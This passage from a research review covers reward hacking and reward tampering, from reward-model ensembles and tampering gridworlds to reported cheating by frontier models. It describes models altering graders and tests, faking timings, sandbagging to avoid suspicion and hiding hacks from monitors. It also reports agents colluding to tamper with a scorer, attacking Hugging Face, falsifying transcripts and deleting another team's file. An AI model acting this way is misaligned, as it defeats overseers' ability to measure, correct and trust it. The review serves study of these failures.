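Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with real human preference data. They compared ensembles of reward models that shared the same pretraining (the initial training on general text) with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the chosen answer higher than the starting policy's answer in 85.3% of cases when the choice was made with a single reward model, 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90% with a separate-pretraining ensemble. Separate pretraining also helped in reinforcement learning, but it is expensive and didn't remove reward hacking.

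Some hacks worked on every reward model in the ensemble. About 8% of answers in the data for a helpful assistant were lists, compared with roughly 50% of the model's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded overall quality. When training rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

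Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding models doesn't solve this. If each of J models has an error variance of σ², and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.2σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ² with five models and 0.505σ² with a hundred.

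Disagreement between the models can't reveal errors they all share. If every model overrates lists by one point, their scores are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell these cases apart, so the designer needs outside evidence of quality. A single noisy check isn't enough, because its errors look like errors shared by all the models. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two checks with unrelated errors, such as a program that verifies the answer and a separate judge.

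### A legal model that stopped answering

Developers also train models against automatic scores that involve no human comparisons. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately chose a bad score for legal questions. It rewarded citations, legal terms and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. They trained Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no question and tested it on 320 new questions.

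| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a proper final answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, when it gave one | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The proxy reward rose throughout, but the model mostly stopped answering yes or no. The 65.7% figure comes from only about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model could still reason as well as before.

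A limit on response length may explain at least part of the collapse. The instructions required the answer on the last line, and the software capped responses at 256 tokens. Responses averaged about 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many may have been cut off before the model reached its answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that this could account for the entire drop, and that testing the model with a higher limit would settle the question. They also ran the training only once.

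Even so, the proxy caused the problem by rewarding length beyond what would fit. Asking for the answer first and capping the length reward would be easy fixes. Unlike in the curves above, accuracy did not rise at first. On a separate set of 84 questions, it fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476. When a proxy doesn't measure correctness, there is little reason to expect even a temporary improvement in accuracy.

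One of the researchers' own monitoring scores also failed. They designed it to detect responses that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length, so it reached its maximum and stopped distinguishing between responses. A citation check did no better because it looked only at format, and it passed all 12 case names it found in one set of responses.

### What a gold model cannot show

The researchers in the legal study knew the right answers, but most of the other experiments used another model's scores as the "true" reward. This method is still common. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a large gold model to label comparisons for its repeated rounds of training.

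A gold model can share mistakes with the proxies, and comparing their scores does not reveal those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when they evaluated their policies with both a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies and a language model that had not seen those data. They found more reward hacking with the language model. Measurements that rely on a closely related gold model may therefore understate the harm.

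The gold model can also be wrong. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers was a sentence about a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge".

Better gold models would reduce such errors, but they would still predict what raters choose, which can differ from what is good for people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out this second source of overoptimisation. They cite a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A perfect model of those raters' choices would have scored the trick as a success. Likewise, if raters prefer answers that flatter them, a gold model trained on their choices will give more flattering answers higher scores, and the measured curve will keep rising as flattery increases.

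## Reward tampering: how an agent can change the measurement itself

In the experiments with gold models, a policy could exploit the proxy's mistakes but could not change the proxy. An agent that acts in the same world as its own reward process may be able to change the reward function, its inputs or the feedback that trains it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward that such an agent receives at step t as

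observed reward = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

The agent observes the reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the reward function's settings at step t. The true reward is R(Sₜ; Θ*), where Θ* is the settings that match what the designers want. Because Θₜ can change during a run, an agent can raise its observed reward either by improving the state or by altering the settings.

A user who corrects a bad reward function also alters the settings, so altering them isn't always tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that an agent tampers with its reward function when its influence breaks a condition that designers rely on, for example that the agent doesn't edit the code or dodge corrections.

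Reward tampering is close to metric manipulation in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. Even a perfect reward function doesn't remove the incentive to tamper, because the agent can still gain by replacing it with one that gives higher rewards. The only exception is a function that already gives every state the highest possible reward, but the agent could learn nothing from it.

### Paths from an action to a reward

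Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to look for incentives to tamper. Each diagram has nodes for the agent's actions, the rewards it maximises and everything else that matters, such as the state and the reward function's settings. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second.

An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if, in a causal diagram, that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to one of its rewards. In the diagram of a standard agent, one path runs from the action through the next state to the reward, which is the one designers want the agent to use. Another path runs through the reward function's settings, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper with them.

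An arrow in the diagram means that one variable may affect another, not that it does. A diagram can therefore prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. Even a proof of absence depends on the diagram being right, because each missing arrow assumes that one variable has no direct effect on another.

When every path from a node to the rewards passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that node is to make it more informative. For example, someone might clean a thermometer because an accurate reading will help them decide what to do next.

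### Five designs in one gridworld

Everitt and colleagues compare several designs in a version of the game with rocks and diamonds. An agent pushes objects around a small grid, and its reward at each step is

Θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + Θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area

The designers want the agent to deliver diamonds and not rocks, so the correct reward settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The game starts with these reversed. If the agent crosses the user's tile, the user corrects both. Two other tiles hold the settings, and stepping on one switches its setting between −1 and +1.

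With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the true reward is 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that has switched both settings to +1 observes a reward of 2. Starting with the right settings wouldn't prevent this, because one step on the rock tile would produce the same result.

The table shows what an optimal agent of each design would do, according to the analysis by Everitt and colleagues.

| Design | What the agent plans to maximise | Behaviour |
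|---|---|---|
| Standard | Rewards from whatever function is in place at the time | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, planning for changes | Future states as today's function scores them, allowing for how a later function would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | Future states as today's function scores them, as if that function would guide all its later actions | Accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |
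| Direct learning | The true reward, inferred from what the user does | Visits the user first, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual | Rewards from the function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a safe policy | Gathers diamonds |

An agent that scores future outcomes with its current reward function loses the obvious reason to tamper, because a more generous function later would not raise the total it is maximising now. But the later function will still control its later actions, so an agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its current function, even if that function is wrong. In the gridworld, it does this by walking around the user, which is itself a form of tampering.

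An agent that ignores future changes has no such reason. It gathers diamonds because its direct route crosses the user's tile, where it receives the correction. It has no incentive to seek correction either, so it would presumably deliver rocks on a grid where the direct route missed the user. It can also act inconsistently, first filling the goal area with rocks and later clearing them out to make room for diamonds.

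Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if, for instance, other people can inspect the function, because the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. Both also assume that today's function scores states of the world and not the settings of later functions. The agent that plans for changes also requires that the function reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

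Designers who worry most about accidental damage to a good reward function might prefer an agent that protects it, but those who expect to correct the function need an agent that ignores future changes to it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning naturally ignores such changes, while some variants of SARSA, a related method, take them into account.

### Learning what the user wants

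A direct-learning agent treats the true reward function as fixed but unknown, and the user's behaviour as evidence about it. Tampering with the evidence wouldn't change the reward function, so the agent's only incentive is to make the evidence more informative. In the gridworld, it goes straight to a user it knows is reliable and ignores any source it knows is unreliable.

The designer has to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the true reward, because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn this relationship from data. Designers often assume that users act roughly rationally in pursuit of what they want, but that assumption doesn't hold for feedback the agent has corrupted. A mistaken assumption could also lead the agent to dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

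The counterfactual design avoids specifying this relationship. The agent maximises the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a harmless fixed policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, regardless of what it has actually done to the user. To do this, the agent must have learned how users update the function, and the same causal process must operate in the real and imagined cases. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

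Neither design rules out harmful ways of gathering information. An agent with an incentive to learn a user's preferences quickly might interrogate the user by force. Everitt and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard: making the agent ignore future changes to the learning process. The user could then switch off the learning if it caused trouble, without resistance from the agent.

### Tampering with the inputs

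An agent can also leave the reward function alone and give it false information. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an extreme version, the delusion box, in which an agent controls everything its reward function observes. A simpler example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination and stops driving.

In a second gridworld from Everitt and colleagues, the agent and its reward function share a camera that shows only four tiles. Stepping on a certain tile adds a fake diamond to the camera's view. The agent gets the highest observed reward by covering all four tiles in the view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving a real diamond.

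When the agent and its reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason to keep the view accurate, because it needs to see where it is going. Giving the reward function a separate camera would remove that reason, even though it might seem safer.

One remedy is to base the reward on the full history of observations and actions instead of the latest observation. If a fixed sequence of actions reliably does the task, the reward function can give reward only for that sequence. In the gridworld, it could reward the agent for moving up one tile, then right, and then stopping. But a designer who knew the right sequence could program it directly. A history-based reward also doesn't stop the agent from replacing the reward function, because the old function can't penalise the agent once a new one is in place.

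Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that had taped pictures of diamonds to its own lens would still need to know where the real diamonds were to predict what it would see after removing the pictures. A reward based on that knowledge would not count the diamonds in the pictures.

This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 and stores this as (0.9, 0.1). If further training reverses the order of the two numbers, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. The beliefs must also track the task, so the agent needs observations that sometimes reveal real progress.

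Everitt and colleagues would rather remove the incentive to tamper than rely on barriers, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. Their remedies are still principles, and they leave practical algorithms to later work.

### Feedback made of movable blocks

Most simulators can't show whether a design avoids tampering, because they send the reward through a channel that the agent can't reach. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a simulated 3D world without such a channel. The agent collects apples and reads its feedback from physical objects called registers. The main type is a pair of blocks whose separation along one axis encodes a number. Pushing one block corrupts the feedback for a single step, while pushing the other corrupts it from then on.

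In the test task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. An agent trained on its observed reward went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. An agent trained to imitate demonstrations gathered apples and left the blocks alone.

REALab is easier than many real settings in one important respect, because an agent can collect apples without touching a register. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues had to place registers close to the apples because agents otherwise didn't explore enough to discover tampering. An assistant that gets its feedback from a person can't avoid that person, because talking to them is part of its job. Kumar and colleagues conclude that failing in REALab is a strong warning about a design, while passing is only weak reassurance.

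### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested a remedy in this world in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). The remedy replaces rewards with approval, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, given its long-term consequences. The agent then has to maximise only the approval of its next action, so it has no incentive to spend several steps setting up an opportunity to tamper. But it can still gain from an action that tampers immediately.

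Decoupling deals with those immediate gains. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. Training uses the feedback only to adjust the probability of the action the agent asked about.

For example, suppose an agent can either work, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. Without decoupling, working scores 1 and pressing scores 10, so the agent learns to press. Now suppose a decoupled agent presses the button half the time. The button adds an average of 5 to the feedback on either action, so working averages 6 and pressing averages 5, and the difference is still 1 in favour of working.

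Uesato and colleagues prove this more generally for corruption of the form

observed feedback = true approval + c

where c may depend on the state that the agent's action leads to, but not on the action it asked about. A bonus that is independent of the question cancels out of the average training update. The supervisor doesn't need to recognise tampering for this to work.

The guarantee fails if an action can raise the feedback about itself without raising the feedback about other actions. Suppose the button adds 10 only to feedback about pressing the button. An agent that presses it half the time then receives average feedback of 5 for pressing and 1 for working. If it presses less than 10% of the time, the average bonus is below 1 and working still scores higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that the method still works if the agent rarely takes such actions.

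They trained agents on the apple task and counted an episode as tampering if observed and true feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
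| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate roughly indicates how often agents disturb them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent disturbed them no more often. Most of the improvement over the standard agent came with approval and short-sighted optimisation, before decoupling was added. These two changes could account for less of the improvement in practice, because a single high-level action, such as an instruction to another program, can start a sequence of tampering.

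The detector became less reliable when an agent was trained to avoid setting it off, as Goodhart's law would predict. On a separate standard agent, it caught every episode with tampering. The researchers then trained an agent with a penalty for setting off the detector, and ended the episode whenever the detector was more than 50% confident. The agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time. Testing the detector only on the first agent would have made it seem more reliable than it was.

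These results average only two training runs per design in one small world, though the reported variation between runs is too small to explain the gap between 78% and 6%. A bigger limitation is that the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. In a real application, people would have to supply accurate approval, even for actions whose results they never see. The agents also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could judge one by one.

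### Whether trained agents pursue reward at all

The causal diagrams describe agents that maximise reward, but training on reward need not produce such an agent. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that it usually won't. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task without getting reward. His essay mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when reward follows them.

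In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts away rubbish. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no motive to seize it, because training has never strengthened a desire for button presses. A robot that cares about tidying might avoid the button, since pressing it repeatedly would make the robot stop tidying.

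Turner argues that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their overriding aim.

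Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, disagreed in the comments. He expects that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever leads to reward will tend to outperform trying to do the task, so training will favour the reward-seeking policy. The two policies score equally only if reward matches the task perfectly, which he calls an extremely strong condition, and human ratings rarely meet it. Lukas Finnveden added that under RLHF an agent can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating.

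Steve Byrnes, another commenter, defended a weaker version of Turner's claim, that agents won't "necessarily" try to maximise reward. An agent might come to value the task early on, while reward and task still coincide, and then deliberately avoid experiences that would change its values. The weaker version seems the most defensible, because Turner's argument shows that training can produce agents with aims other than reward, but not how often it does.

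Whether an agent optimizes for reward also depends on the type of algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum question about the essay, cites the writer Gwern's counter-argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The claim is most plausible for agents that predict the reward of possible plans and pick the best one.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an advanced agent that learns its goal from data and plans how to achieve it. Each reward such an agent receives fits two explanations equally well. The designers may have wanted the state of the world that preceded the reward, or they may have wanted the agent to receive the reward signal. No observation can refute the second explanation, so the agent has a reason to take control of the signal. The argument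 depends on the agent treating reward as evidence about its goal, and Turner doubts that ordinary training produces agents that do this.

The experiments by Uesato and colleagues don't settle the dispute. Their standard agent chose observed reward over apples, which fits Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. But it might have learned to move blocks because doing so had been rewarded before. Its behaviour would look the same either way until someone disconnected the blocks from the feedback. Some registers were too far away for agents to learn to exploit them, which supports Turner's point that training can only strengthen behaviour the agent has tried. Decoupled approval is useful on either view, because its guarantee concerns which actions training strengthens and doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

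Language models complicate Turner's argument because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner did not analyse this case in his 2022 essay. He has since said he considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then, partly for this reason, though he still expects that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

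Turner has also proposed a test that could count against his view. After ordinary training and with no instruction to maximise reward, a model would have to choose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to do so by influencing the signal itself, not merely by finding a shortcut through the task. Repeating the test on a model that had not been exposed to text about reward hacking would help show whether training had created the motive or the model was imitating stories about AI.

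A commenter on *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner's later defence of his essay, doubts that the line between these two behaviours is natural. The commenter suggests asking instead where the agent intervenes on the causal chain that leads to the reward. This is easier to observe than a motive, since a record of the agent's actions can show whether it edited a test or the program that reports the score. A model's stated reasons are weaker evidence, because "to get a higher reward" may only be a loose way of saying "to do well".

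## Tampering and test cheating in language models and agents

Developers train language models extensively on programming tasks, with test results as the reward, and a model can cheat in several ways. It can special-case the tests by writing code that recognises their inputs and returns the expected outputs, which is reward gaming. It can also alter the tests or the scoring code, which is reward tampering. A model may look for information it isn't supposed to have, such as hidden tests or a stored answer, and use it for gaming or tampering.

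Wang and colleagues group rewriting tests with altering logs and misusing tools, because in each case the model changes the medium people use to oversee it. They treat exploiting a judge's blind spots as a separate class.

### How o3 cheated on its tests

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, saw both tampering and the use of unauthorised information in o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it and interfered with the timing so that the routine seemed almost infinitely fast. Another time, o3 redefined equality so that any output would match the right one. On a programming contest problem, it replaced the grading function with one that always gave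 full marks.

METR found that o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, one of two sets of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on the other, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the software around the model was different.

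These figures are probably too low, because detection methods miss some hacks. METR compared two methods on runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI monitor found four real hacks, and a search for suspiciously high scores found three. Only two hacks were caught by both, so the monitor missed at least one and the search missed at least two.

The boat-racing agent had no concept of what its designers wanted, but ignorance doesn't explain o3's behavior on the graphics task. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, though, it consistently answered that its hacks were what the user wanted. METR also added instructions to one task and counted how often o3 planned to hack. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for MIRI, reproduces the results.

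| Instruction added | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With only 20 runs per instruction, chance could explain the differences between rows. But o3 planned to hack in most runs under every instruction. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well on METR's tasks, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

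### From test cheating to other misbehaviour

METR considered most of this behaviour relatively harmless in itself, because o3 described its hacks openly and the resulting code usually failed in obvious ways. The larger worry is that a model rewarded for cheating might learn something more general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues say in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that a model that pursues high scores might eventually try to seize the reward process. They cite Denison and colleagues' *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) and a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues.

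Anthropic's researchers wanted to know what else a model learns when it learns to hack its reward. They told the model about certain hacks, either in its prompt or by first training it on synthetic documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training, where those hacks would work. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe this procedure, which they reproduced at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

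After the model learned to reward hack, it also misbehaved on unrelated tests. According to Rogero, the misbehaviour included deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. RLHF removed it from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

A more successful remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that reward hacking is acceptable. This permission keeps training from rewarding disobedience along with the hack, because the model is still following instructions when it hacks. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why the method works, and that later research found gaps in it. Anthropic's researchers recommended it as one defence among several.

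In the study, the model had help discovering the hacks, and the researchers chose tasks on which the hacks would work. These artificial steps make the study better evidence of what can happen once a model has learned to hack than of how often ordinary training produces such a model. Golechha and colleagues reply that documents about reward hacking could easily get into a model's initial training data, and may already have done so.

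Their own results, from two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, were less consistent. When the prompt explained the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most training settings. With about 70,000 synthetic documents and no hints in the prompt, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Wider misbehaviour did not reliably follow. Among the models that had only the documents, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo had the highest average misalignment rate, 12.8% across six tests. Most of this came from one test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. Its rate on every other test was 5.5% or lower. In a second run with a different random seed, it framed the colleague 39% of the time. When the researchers combined the documents with hints in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack, but its misalignment score fell.

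Training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, also made two of the four models more misaligned, an effect Anthropic had not reported. Some of the open models' misbehaviour may therefore have come from training on documents about hacking rather than from being rewarded for it. A control group without working hacks helps to separate the two causes. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo was clearly more misaligned than its control, but the difference was less certain for the worst 7-billion-parameter run because its control had also become more misaligned.

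### Training against hacks

The obvious remedy is to have a second model check for hacks and lower the reward when it finds one. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and METR confirmed with OpenAI that o3's hacks were clear enough in its reasoning for a classifier to detect them.

According to Rogero, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when such a monitor becomes part of the reward, models can learn to disguise their reasoning while continuing to hack. METR cites the same work as evidence that strong optimisation pressure teaches a model to evade the monitor rather than stop hacking. The tampering detector that Uesato and colleagues built failed in much the same way.

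METR would rather use the monitor to find a flaw and then fix the scoring function, so that the hack no longer raises the score and the model has no reason to hide its reasoning. Rogero reports broad agreement that making tests and environments harder to exploit reduces hacking. This doesn't necessarily stop the hacking, because a capable model may look for another exploit. When the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain ways of retrieving solutions from GitHub, a site for sharing code, its agents tried other commands.

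Penalties can work in simpler settings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) compares them with inoculation prompting in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one environment, the model could overwrite the tests for its code, and in the other, a medical conversation, it earned part of its reward by flattering the user. The best interventions brought performance to about the level of a model trained where hacking was impossible. This is weak evidence about production training, because researchers who build an environment around a known hack can recognise it more easily than developers who must find unknown ones.

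Another approach is to examine how training changes the model's parameters instead of what the model writes. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main direction of these changes shifted much more in runs with hacking than in clean runs. The researchers therefore restricted training to directions taken from a clean run, which delayed the use of shortcuts on mathematical reasoning and preserved more of the model's real ability. However, the method requires a clean run that can be trusted.

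### A measurement that depends on cheating

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if it exploited a bug in the evaluation or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

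| How METR scores cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

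METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's reasoning, and its internal monitoring had caught relevant incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

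GPT-5.6 Sol was not an isolated case. Rogero collects several others from 2026:

- METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 attempt to hack in about 80% of runs on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode.
- On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic found two runs in which the same model worked out which benchmark it was taking and recovered the answers, as well as 16 failed attempts.
- Cursor, a company that makes coding software, had another model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. It judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

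In July, the UK AI Security Institute reported similar behaviour on cybersecurity tasks. All five frontier models it tested cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Højmark and colleagues cite a more calculated case from Anthropic, in which a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers and submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

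The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero reports that Cursor found they did, except for OpenAI's models. More capable models also cheated more on the benchmark ImpossibleBench, except for Anthropic's, but they cheated less on another benchmark, SpecBench.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

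Each task required an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a program and submit a secret code as proof, but many of the agents were mistakenly given tasks in which the weakness was impossible to exploit. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the codes without doing the tasks. They kept going because they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any code obtained in the wrong way.

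As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the codes the agents already had would have been enough to cheat. The agents still began large joint projects to fool the scorer, tamper with it or alter the records it might read. The attack grew out of this work. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack's main aim seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

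The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the material. Their data missed a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but it removed nothing the investigators considered important beyond what the report discloses. Their conclusion about the motive rests partly on the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, which may not fully explain why those agents acted.

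### Lower cheating rates in late 2026

By the end of the year, some new models cheated much less in tests. In December, Gray Swan, an AI security company, published hacking rates for 25 scenarios across 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in only 0.8% of cases, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had also developed CheatBench, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports its results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post about a benchmark that was still in development, gives a third set of figures.

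| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench | peralice's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | – | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% | about 30% |
| Grok | 50.9% (version 4.7) | 78% | – |
| Gemini | 62.8% (3.8 Flash) | 75% | – |

The figures for Opus 5.5 range from 4.1% to about 30%, so a single rate is not very informative without a description of the test. Definitions also differ. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan's definition covers any crossing of a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. This was at least careless, but it wasn't test cheating in the sense of the earlier cases.

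A low cheating rate may also mean that the model recognises the test. peralice took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2 had also made some of its cheating hard to spot. The numbers it reported using differed slightly from those in its code, and peralice at first assumed that the grader had flagged honest work by mistake. The model also exploited accidental flaws in a separate task that had no deliberate trap. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Still, the results fit the pattern METR had warned about, and they mean that developers can't take a fall in measured cheating as proof that the model has stopped cheating.

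Cheating also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites an analysis in which Transluce, a research organisation, searched conversations between programmers and coding agents for cases where the agent lied about its success or weakened the monitoring of its work. Transluce rated nearly 2% of the conversations as severe cases.

### Pursuit of reward or learned habits

Turner and his critics disagreed about whether training produces agents that pursue reward, and most of these cases fit either view. The models may be working out what a grader will reward, or they may be repeating tricks that earned reward in badly built training tasks. Højmark and colleagues' companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that a model can learn to skip difficult tests without reasoning about its reward.

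The explanations predict different behavior when a model's beliefs about the grader change. A model that pursues reward should follow the grader's new preference, while a model with a fixed habit should behave as before. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this difference to measure what they call reward-seeking.

They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is

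gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when users prefer it

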